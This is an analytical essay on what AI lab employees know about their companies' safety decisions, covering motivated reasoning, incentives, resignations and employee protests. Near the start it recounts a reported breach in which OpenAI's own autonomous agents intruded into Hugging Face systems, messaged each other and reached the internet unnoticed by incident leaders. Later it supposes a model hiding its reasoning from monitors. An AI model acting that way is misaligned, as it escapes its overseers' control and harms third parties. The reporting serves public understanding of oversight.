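| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

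Hugging Face thus publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The company reached that conclusion without the leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked analysis of the attack commands, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its security team instead used an openly available model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, noticed that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human thief could sell, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

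Identifying the culprit took records from both inside and outside OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced after the attack, and it had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

This is evidence against the idea that employees in general see trouble first, but it also supports a narrower version of premise 2. More than six weeks before the attack, one team had seen agents messaging each other and reaching the internet. OpenAI writes that the significance of those messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Some employees had some of the important evidence, but the people who needed it either did not receive it or did not think it was important.

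OpenAI's account deserves some caution, since a company looks better if its leaders missed a warning than if they ignored one. The leaders in question also ran incident response and may not have been the executives who set strategy. OpenAI's outside reviewers could not settle what anyone knew in May because, according to Fortune (2026), the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

Once the attack was public, it alarmed employees at labs that weren't involved. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that incidents like this one had added to his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. His training surely helped him understand what had happened at OpenAI, but the incident was already public, so this part of his warning didn't depend on access to secrets.

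### Staff, time and computing power

Employees can often see firsthand what leadership gives up for safety. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, and sources said the company had allowed nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. That October, Miles Brundage said OpenAI was disbanding the team he led, which worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and moving its staff to other teams.

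Some of the most useful knowledge employees have is about staffing and the time allowed for tests, because it is concrete and bears directly on leadership's priorities. Members of a safety team know how many colleagues have left and how many days they had for a test, numbers an outsider could not easily collect. Newspapers disagreed on how many Anthropic staff had moved to safety work, but an employee could probably find the answer in the staff directory.

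Employees can see some of a lab's decisions more easily than they can judge them. Nine days of testing may be reckless for a model with new abilities but tolerable for one that resembles its predecessor. Disbanding a team may end its work or spread it through the company. A researcher whose request for computing power is turned down knows that her project won't run, but she may not know whether the chips went to a product launch, another safety team or nobody because a data centre was late. The managers who allocate all the computing power know, but most of them are close to the leadership.

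### Research that stays unpublished

The people who wrote a paper, reviewed it or decided against publishing it can criticise the company for burying it, but outsiders who have never heard of it cannot.

OpenAI's economic research team had a dispute of this kind in 2025. WIRED's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cites four anonymous sources. They said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. Gizmodo mentions data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of such findings.

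Tom Cunningham, one of those who left OpenAI, departed in September 2025 and later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. In a later report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, the company said part of its role was to find out where AI is changing the economy and "disseminate this data widely".

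This evidence comes closer than any other from AI labs to supporting premise 2 as stated, because team members had seen a choice by management that outsiders could not see. Cunningham also put his complaint in writing to people who would have known if it was false. But researchers tend to think their own work deserves publication, and a company may reject a paper because it is weak. OpenAI's later promise doesn't settle the matter either, since a company can publish plenty of data and still leave out unwelcome findings. Settling it would mean comparing drafts of similar quality to see whether those with bad news for AI were harder to get published. Only a handful of people could make that comparison, and an engineer elsewhere at OpenAI would have seen only the published papers, like everyone else.

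### Meetings, group chats and lobbying

Most employees hear their chief executive speak more often and more freely than the public does. In September 2026 Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Two people who attended described his remarks to the New York Times, and Bloomberg had already reported on the meeting. Within days he publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

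In this case employees learned of their leader's position slightly before everybody else. A chief executive who addresses the whole staff must expect his remarks to leak, so employees may learn little more from a large meeting than from a press release. They can learn more from smaller meetings, especially when people argue about a particular launch, but far fewer of them attend. Long-serving staff remember what leaders told them earlier, so they can notice when a firm commitment turns into an aspiration, even if the company never announced the commitment publicly.

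Employees also pool what they know. After Coxon resigned, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his warning in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to a dozen employees who spoke to the New York Times. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote. In these conversations, employees can learn things that official channels don't share between teams, or even between companies. They learn less about matters that nobody in the conversation has dealt with, which often include lobbying.

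A lab's lobbyists and lawyers may work on a bill for months without researchers hearing of it. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, some of the company's technical staff may well have been seeing it for the first time, though there seems to be no public evidence of how many already knew about it. Company statements can also be incomplete. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points to reporting by Veronica Irwin on key details missing from OpenAI's statements about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). An OpenAI engineer who relied on those statements would have known less than Irwin and no more than a careful newspaper reader.

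### What executives know

Executives can fairly reply that their researchers lack some relevant information, including about negotiations with governments. NDTV, citing an Axios newsletter about AI systems that could break into well-protected networks, reported that Anthropic privately warned government officials about its Mythos model before releasing it. By mid-2026, officials were also involved in deciding who could use the most capable models. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives complained that these decisions were ad hoc. An employee who sees a release speed up or stall may blame the chief executive for something an official privately requested.

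Finances are also largely kept from employees. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported that both companies filed confidential paperwork for stock market listings in 2026. The people preparing those filings knew how long their company could keep paying for computing power and what a three-month delay would cost, while most researchers could only guess. Executives also get legal advice. Two people told the New York Times that both companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause. An engineer who doesn't know about that advice may see a refusal to negotiate a pause with rivals as greed.

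Employees should be slow to assume that a decision they can't explain has no good explanation. But executives can use the possibility of confidential reasons to excuse almost anything. Employees can't weigh a threat or a negotiation they aren't allowed to hear about, and a leader who wants to race has an incentive to say that the secret facts favour racing.

Many of leadership's reasons need not be secret. Newspapers have covered the general worries about antitrust law and Chinese competitors, and a company can explain how much weight it gives them without revealing a rival's plans or its own bank balance. Where details must stay secret for a while, as in a security warning, leadership can disclose them later and let people check whether they were as serious as it claimed. If leaders do this regularly, people have some reason to trust them the next time they withhold details, rather than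 having to take their claims on faith.

Executives don't always know more than employees. The May warning at OpenAI didn't register with the people in charge of incidents, and other test results could easily seem less serious by the time they reach executives. Multiple employees told Mills that executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the safety risks were. Researchers don't know what constrains the executives, but if these employees are right, the executives also don't grasp what the researchers have found.

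### From a test result to a motive

Suppose a researcher at a lab finds that a new model hides its reasoning from monitors. She may conclude that the model is dangerous, that the company should not train a larger one, and that executives will train it anyway because they want a successful stock market listing. Her access as an employee helps her much less with each successive conclusion.

An employee who tests a model is well placed to judge whether it hides its reasoning. She can repeat the test, change the conditions and ask colleagues to look for mistakes. The fired OpenAI researchers' claim to see risks first is most believable for findings of this kind. Even then, it applies only to the employees who do the testing.

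Whether to train the larger model is a question of strategy. Her finding matters a great deal to that decision, and might settle it if the danger is great enough and nobody knows how to contain it. Usually she would also need to know what rivals are about to do, whether the government would enforce a pause, how good the planned safeguards are and how much safety work the delay would allow. No one employee is likely to know all of that, but a group drawn from research, security, policy and finance might know nearly all of it. Executives see more of the picture than most of their staff, but they also have more to gain or lose from the decision.

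She has the least evidence for her belief about motives. Mills's sources said they *feared* that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction about how people will behave under pressure. IBTimes UK noted that the Axios report included no response from executives to that charge. Even if the prediction were accurate, the motive would remain uncertain, because an executive who trains the model may want money, sincerely believe that a rival would do worse, or never have understood the test result.

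Employees can judge an executive's motives a little better if they know what he had heard before deciding and what he did on earlier occasions when safety was expensive. The people most likely to know are those who were present when the decisions were made. Fortune reported that at OpenAI in 2024, Mira Murati often had to adjudicate between safety researchers and the more commercially minded team. She must have learned a good deal about what her fellow executives cared about, but as chief technology officer she was part of the leadership that employees were supposed to be judging.

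## How far an insider's judgement can be trusted

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both worked at Anthropic and feared that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that he and others at the company did worry about this, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

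Employees who know the facts about a lab can still misjudge its leadership, because pay, friendships and pride can all affect how they interpret those facts. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want. People usually don't notice they are doing this, so an employee can be badly wrong about the company without lying.

### Experiments on self-serving judgement

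Some of the best evidence comes from bargaining over a legal case. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of students the papers from a real Texas lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each student guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for a close guess, and then the two tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both students money, and if they never agreed, the judge's award determined what each received.

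Half of the 94 pairs learned their roles before reading the papers. In that half, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their roles after reading. Their guesses were only about $6,900 apart on average, and 6% failed to settle. Everyone had the same papers and the same reason to guess accurately, so the distortion came from knowing their side while they read. Lab employees are usually in that position, since they learn most of what they know about their company after joining it.

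Professionals show a similar bias outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information and describes a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side listed the nearby districts it considered comparable with its own. Average salaries were about $700 higher on the unions' lists than on the boards', and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. People who judge a lab also have to choose what to compare it with, and a flattering choice can mislead them even if they get every fact right.

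Auditors are a closer parallel to safety researchers, because a company pays them to judge it. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman had people read about a fictional company for sale and estimate its value. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private one, and they earned more if the private one was close to impartial experts' valuation. Even in private, the sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, so they seem to have believed their own biased figures.

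In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article on this research, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore put the private gap at 30%. They also described a test in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. The auditors were 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined the company had hired them than if they imagined working for an outside investor.

None of these people were AI researchers, so the experiments can't show how large the bias is at a lab. It could well be larger, because the students had a few dollars at stake and kept their roles for about an hour, whereas lab employees may have a fortune at stake and hold their jobs for years. But the bias also depends on ambiguous evidence. If a researcher misreports a test of whether a model cheats, colleagues can rerun the test and will probably point out the error. No one can check how the last three years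 would have gone without Anthropic. Employees' judgement is therefore most at risk on the large questions about their company, where their access to information also helps them least.

Plaintiffs and defendants were both biased in the experiments, so the same bias may affect a company's critics as well as its defenders. An employee who has publicly accused the leadership has also taken a side.

Students became less biased when they had to look for weaknesses in their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had some pairs list these weaknesses before bargaining. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. Warning people about the bias helped much less. In another experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein recount, students who read about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own guesses.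 So outsiders have little reason to trust an employee just because he says he is aware of his biases. They have more reason to trust him if he can state the best case against his own view.

### Shares and pay

Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, which appeared after the company's share listing. Owning shares biases employees in favour of leadership when it chooses growth over a safer, slower course. They won't necessarily approve of every such choice, since a disaster could make their shares worthless. If leadership delayed a product for safety, their shares would give them a reason to side with critics who wanted to go faster.

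Promising the shares to charity only partly solves the problem, because a donor who cares deeply about his cause may want the share price to rise just as much as someone saving for a house does. According to one employee, Anthropic has offered to add three dollars for every dollar that some early staff give away.

Critics can have money at stake as well, such as a job at a rival or a grant from a funder who shares their opinion. But some have clearly acted against their financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but he could still have been mistaken.

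### Admired leaders

Loyalty usually makes employees judge leadership more favourably. Those who have watched a chief executive agonise over a decision may come to trust his intentions, and then trust his judgement without checking it. A former employee quoted by The Week said that many at Anthropic think they are building AI to benefit all humanity, and so consider it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power". They may be right about the goal, but an outsider would still want to know who could take the power back.

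Loyalty is also hard to separate from money. When OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, their admiration for him and their shares both gave them reason to, so we can't tell from the revolt which mattered more. Staff can also be loyal to a critic. If a respected scientist quits over safety, half a team may adopt his opinions out of deference, to leadership's disadvantage.

Deferring to leaders is sometimes sensible, because they know things about governments and finances that researchers don't. But an employee who agrees with the chief executive only because she trusts him hasn't given outsiders a second opinion.

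### Who joins and who leaves

People who think nobody should build advanced AI rarely apply to a company that builds it, so staff are more likely than outsiders to agree with leadership that the company should exist. They may also be more likely to agree with critics that AI is dangerous, because a lab known for caution attracts people who already feared it. Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He may be right about what they believe, but they are not a neutral sample of people who understand the technology.

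The mix of recruits also changes as a company grows rich. Amodei was worried that new hires weren't joining for the company's mission, according to *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026). Such recruits may be less likely to believe whatever their leaders say about saving the world, but they may care more about the share price.

If critics are more likely than contented staff to leave a lab, a survey of current staff will understate discontent and interviews with former staff will overstate it. Consider a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 200 of whom think leadership is failing the public. In one year, 100 of these critics leave, along with 40 people who are content. Critics now make up about 12% of the remaining staff and 71% of those who left, compared with 20% of the original staff. The contented leavers are also less likely to write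 an open letter about the leadership.

Some critics do stay, however, including Hubinger and many of the employees who told Mills that their companies' strongest models could not be released safely. A current employee's warning avoids the distortion that departures cause, though someone with a career to protect may soften it.

### The opinions of colleagues

Employees who spend their days together hear the same arguments many times, but rarely hear the best opposing argument from someone who believes it. This strengthens whichever view the group already holds. It favours leadership at a company where employees mostly trust the executives, but could just as easily favour the critics in a safety team that has been through several bad incidents.

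It also makes agreement among colleagues hard to interpret. When Coxon's colleagues said they shared his fears, many of them may have separately seen evidence that alarmed them, or a few may have seen it and told the others.

### Shaya Zarkesh's change of mind

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes several of these pressures from experience. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left around August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

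He thinks Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise and chooses altruistic people, and greed plays little part in his account. But employees who believe their company will do more good than its rivals also have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

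Zarkesh argues that this reasoning gives the company a motive to think badly of its competitors, because its own acceleration is harder to defend if they are fairly responsible. Employees have a similar personal motive, since someone whose identity rests on doing good finds it very painful to consider that his work may be doing harm. Zarkesh writes that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left", and Yoshua Bengio has made a similar admission.

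For example, he now calls his earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). Yet he had noticed the group pressure at the time. ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, reports that he called the company's culture a hive mind while he worked there, but did not realise that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies. He was much like the students who read about bias but failed to correct for it.

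He praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. He also counts its recent decisions to bring in outside evaluators, delay training its next model and move researchers to safety work as real sacrifices. But he concludes that the company has sped up the race and that its hostility towards OpenAI and China has made cooperation harder.

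The letter is strong evidence that a thoughtful employee can misjudge his company for years, but weaker evidence that his new opinion is correct. After leaving one group, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people in others, including employees of rival labs, who have their own reasons to seem trustworthy. His reservations also grew firmer after he gave up his job, as one would expect if they were right, but also if he wanted to believe he had made the right decision. Readers can check what he says about the pledges Anthropic dropped, but it is much harder to check whether a friendlier Anthropic would have got more cooperation from OpenAI.

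### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He explained his decision publicly before he started.

He openly criticizes his own employer. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and he thinks Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He says that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies go ahead.

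Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He thinks it is unusually likely to use its position as a leading lab to study the most capable models, show the world credible evidence of danger and support regulation with authority. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. This view depends on comparing Anthropic with other labs, which is the kind of judgement Zarkesh came to distrust in himself. Carlsmith recognises part of the difficulty when he says that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should also ask what its staff would be doing instead.

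He has another argument that doesn't rely on the comparison. His job could do good even if Anthropic does harm overall, because someone has to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and a slowdown would only allow more time for that work. Zarkesh's criticisms of the company don't refute this argument. But employees of almost any harmful company could say something similar, so its strength depends on the case for the particular job.

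Carlsmith took his own possible bias seriously. He had published his main views on AI before joining Anthropic, and he got the company to agree that he could keep writing about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see its shares collapse.

However, Carlsmith accepted shares, partly for charitable reasons and partly for personal ones, including freedom and the ability to help his family. One critic objected that a person assessing Claude's design shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum if he finds it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said he might give up the shares later. Another Anthropic employee said that his own shares barely affected his decisions, and that his social circle and his secure, high-status job were more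 likely to bias him. That employee may be right about himself, but the people who valued the fictional company presumably also thought they were being fair.

Carlsmith wrote his essay before he had worked at Anthropic, so it can't confirm or refute what Zarkesh saw inside. But readers can use it to check his later judgement. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone, and that he wished he were more confident it would do so. If he ever decides it won't have to, readers can ask what new evidence persuaded him, and whether that evidence would persuade someone who owns no shares in the company.

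### Choosing between insiders who disagree

Outsiders can't inspect the models or sit in on the meetings, so they have to judge insiders as well as their claims. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studies this problem by asking how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, how people who know the field rate each expert, their interests and biases, and their track records.

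A layperson may not follow all of the experts' arguments but can notice whether one expert answers another's objections. Carlsmith and Zarkesh both do well by this test, because each sets out much of the case against his own position. But a quick, fluent speaker may seem better informed than a hesitant one who knows more.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they haven't thought independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Because they would agree with him whether or not he was right, even a thousand followers add no evidence that he is. Few lab employees are that obedient, so the 1,324 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but much weaker than 1,324 independent opinions.

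*Ratings by others* are often based mainly on qualifications, which are weak evidence of whether somebody can judge executives. It is more useful to know what the person worked on. Zarkesh's former colleagues could confirm that he ran a research infrastructure team, which would have taught him a lot about how Anthropic trains models but perhaps little about its dealings with OpenAI.

A statement carries more weight if it could harm the speaker's interests. While OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, Fortune (2026) reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky. His warning is more informative than praise for the company's safeguards would have been. But it isn't entirely against his interests, because a warning about how powerful AI is becoming can also advertise it.

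*Track records* are often the most useful, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. A layperson can't calculate when an eclipse will happen but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Part of what anonymous employees told Mills in November 2026 has already passed a similar test. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, notes that Amodei confirmed some of her reporting when he disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed training. This supports the claim that people at the company were worried, but not yet the claim that the models are unsafe.

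Leaders can also be judged by their track records. Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, complains that no AI company has followed through on its calls to slow down. This is too harsh, since the same article lists Anthropic's delay and a pause in training at OpenAI, but it is fair to compare how often leaders have asked for rules with how rarely they have accepted a burdensome one.

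### What a resignation or a document should change

A rule of probability called Bayes' theorem can show how much one piece of evidence should change an outsider's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's leaders are cutting corners on safety, which is odds of 3 to 7. Then a researcher resigns in public. The outsider thinks such a resignation was 90% likely if the leaders are cutting corners and 60% likely if they aren't. Multiplying the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, raises them to 4.5 to 7, which is about 39%. The resignation should therefore raise the outsider's estimate by only nine points, even if the news was dramatic.

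The figure is as high as 60% because large companies lose people for many reasons. According to Global News, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing in a letter that the "world is in peril" from a series of connected crises and that he felt called to write and to study poetry. A careful lab could easily lose someone for such reasons. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same month, objected to its move into advertising, which gave outsiders a specific decision to examine.

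Suppose that instead of a resignation, the outsider sees a document that others can check, such as a dated test report showing that leaders released a model after its safeguards had failed. If such a document is 20 times as likely to exist when leaders are cutting corners as when they aren't, the odds that they are cutting corners rise from 3:7 to 60:7, and the probability rises from 30% to about 90%. With both the document and the resignation, the probability would be about 93%, provided that the two are independent evidence.

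That condition matters a great deal when many employees speak up. If ten people resigned and each had decided independently, with the same 90% and 60% chances, the probability would rise from 30% to 96%. If nine of them were following the tenth, it would rise only to 39%, the same as for a single resignation.

The absence of resignations is also evidence. On the original numbers, it would lower the probability from 30% to about 10%. But this assumes that someone would almost certainly resign if things were bad, and research on corporate fraud suggests that employees often keep quiet. If the chance of a resignation were instead 45% when things were bad and 30% when they weren't, a resignation would still raise the probability to 39%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 25%.

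The figure of 20 for the document is also generous. It applies only if somebody has confirmed that the report is genuine and has found out what happened next, since the leaders may have fixed the safeguards the next day. A single alarming email from a long discussion might be only twice as likely if leaders are cutting corners as if they are not, which would raise the probability that they are from 30% to 46%.

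## How much employees can change a lab's strategy

An employee who judges the leadership correctly may still be unable to change what it does. Premise 3 of the argument for employees is that insiders can affect whether a lab serves the public interest. Their influence depends on how badly the lab needs them and how much the leadership would lose by giving way.

### Why a lab might listen

The 2025 commentary for Brookings makes the clearest case that employees have influence. Its author, who has invested in AI for more than a decade, attributes this influence to supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most jobs at a company like Airbnb, but very few can build a model better than the best existing one. Many of them spent years earning a doctorate, so a lab that loses them can't quickly replace them.

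Losing a whole team at once hurts a lab more than losing the same number of people one at a time, because nobody remains to teach their successors which experiments failed and why the system works as it does. The team may also take this knowledge to a rival or start one, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did.

A lab also needs a good reputation among the people it hopes to recruit. Amodei says that when a company loses a recruit to Anthropic because of a safety practice, it becomes more interested in that practice, although he runs Anthropic and so isn't neutral.

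Employees can also influence a lab without leaving. According to the Brookings piece, they help decide what to build, how to test it and whom to hire, and a few committed people can affect development because building anything new takes many people. Outsiders seldom hear when an engineer quietly declines to build a feature, so it is hard to say how often employees use this influence.

The author is a venture capitalist, so he can profit when talented employees leave to start companies, and he counts such departures among the signs of employees' power. He writes that lab executives agree with him in private, but readers can't check that. Besides conceding limits on budgets and on what one person can stop, he admits that when people resign because they lack influence, others take their place. This matters more than he allows, because a lab has little reason to fear resignations if it can easily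 replace the people who quit.

Alex Turner, who researched AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that in January 2026 he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. He judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might care if ten who were hard to replace did, or even one. If he is right, most employees can influence a large decision only by persuading a hard-to-replace colleague to take their side.

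### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees demanded that the company pull out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage to help choose targets. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports, without exact figures, that thousands signed a petition and several people resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

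Besides leaving one programme, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. According to Turner, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year.

Employee pressure is the most likely explanation for Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract, since management defended it until the protests grew. But giving way cost Google fairly little money, because Maven was a single programme and most of the company's revenue came from advertising. The protests also embarrassed the company in public, so its leaders may have worried about customers and the press as much as about losing engineers.

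The employees got Google out of Maven, but Palantir and other contractors took over the work. Until recently, those contractors included Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

### What became of Google's promises

Google was soon working with the military again. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to deny military users access to its technology. Months later, employees said they had received no meaningful response, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. That year Google also fired more than two dozen people who protested Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons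 and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

The largest test came in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner and some friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose such a deal. In April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

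Google signed the deal on the day they sent the letter, as The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. Senior managers had repeatedly told staff that Google wouldn't sign, and many employees learned of the deal from news stories shared in group chats. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, Google cannot veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

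Several changes may explain why employees won in 2018 but lost in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had made it harder to organise by shutting down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Google's leaders could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

The government's threat was probably more important than any of these. After Anthropic refused the terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. Google's leaders therefore had to weigh their staff's anger against the risk of similar treatment. Employees may still have had some leverage, but the leaders' decision shows that the Pentagon had more.

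### The star who might have stopped the deal

Turner had hoped to apply his theory that one indispensable person might be enough. Dean helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for stricter contract terms and a review body headed by Dean, so that Dean would have something specific to demand from Pichai. He also found several senior colleagues willing to back Dean.

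Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, a bold step for a competitor's executive, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave. Turner also sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff. As far as Turner knows, they never evaluated it. So nobody has really tested whether a star employee could have stopped the contract. The people with the most leverage may also be the least inclined to use it, since they tend to have good relationships with the leadership and a lot to lose.

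Dean left Google in August, more than three months after it signed the deal, although Pichai tried to keep him. No public information connects his departure with the deal. Even if the deal was his reason, leaving then could affect only later decisions, such as whether to renew it.

The protests did worry some Pentagon officials, an effect the Brookings piece leaves out. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier. The court brief added to their fear that the company might back out again. That fear may have delayed the deal, but it didn't prevent it.

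More people left after the signing. Turner resigned in June, and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, also quit over the contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had joined to work on electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using up sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In response to the resignations, a Google spokesperson said the company follows a consistent process for public contracts, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. There is no public sign that Google reopened the agreement.

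Google was losing valuable people for other reasons at the same time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left for competing labs, and a major model was months late. The departures support the claim that researchers are scarce and that labs compete hard for them. But if the researchers were leaving for better prospects, dropping the Pentagon deal wouldn't have kept them, and Google had little reason to treat their departures as an argument against it.

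Employees did a little better at OpenAI, which had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February. Staff objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned on principle, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so employees were not solely responsible for his response. Employees' objections may count for more when customers share them.

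Google's ethics reviews still have some value. The company withdrew from the competition for a drone swarm contract, apparently after such a review. So employees may have a better chance against a project that is plainly a weapon than against a general agreement whose uses nobody at Google will see.

### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" had far more support inside the labs than the protest against Google's Pentagon deal. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the GitHub user akrolsmir, reproduces the list of signatories as of 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly all the entries came from four companies. The responses in the table come from ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report.

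| Company | Signatories | Among them | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
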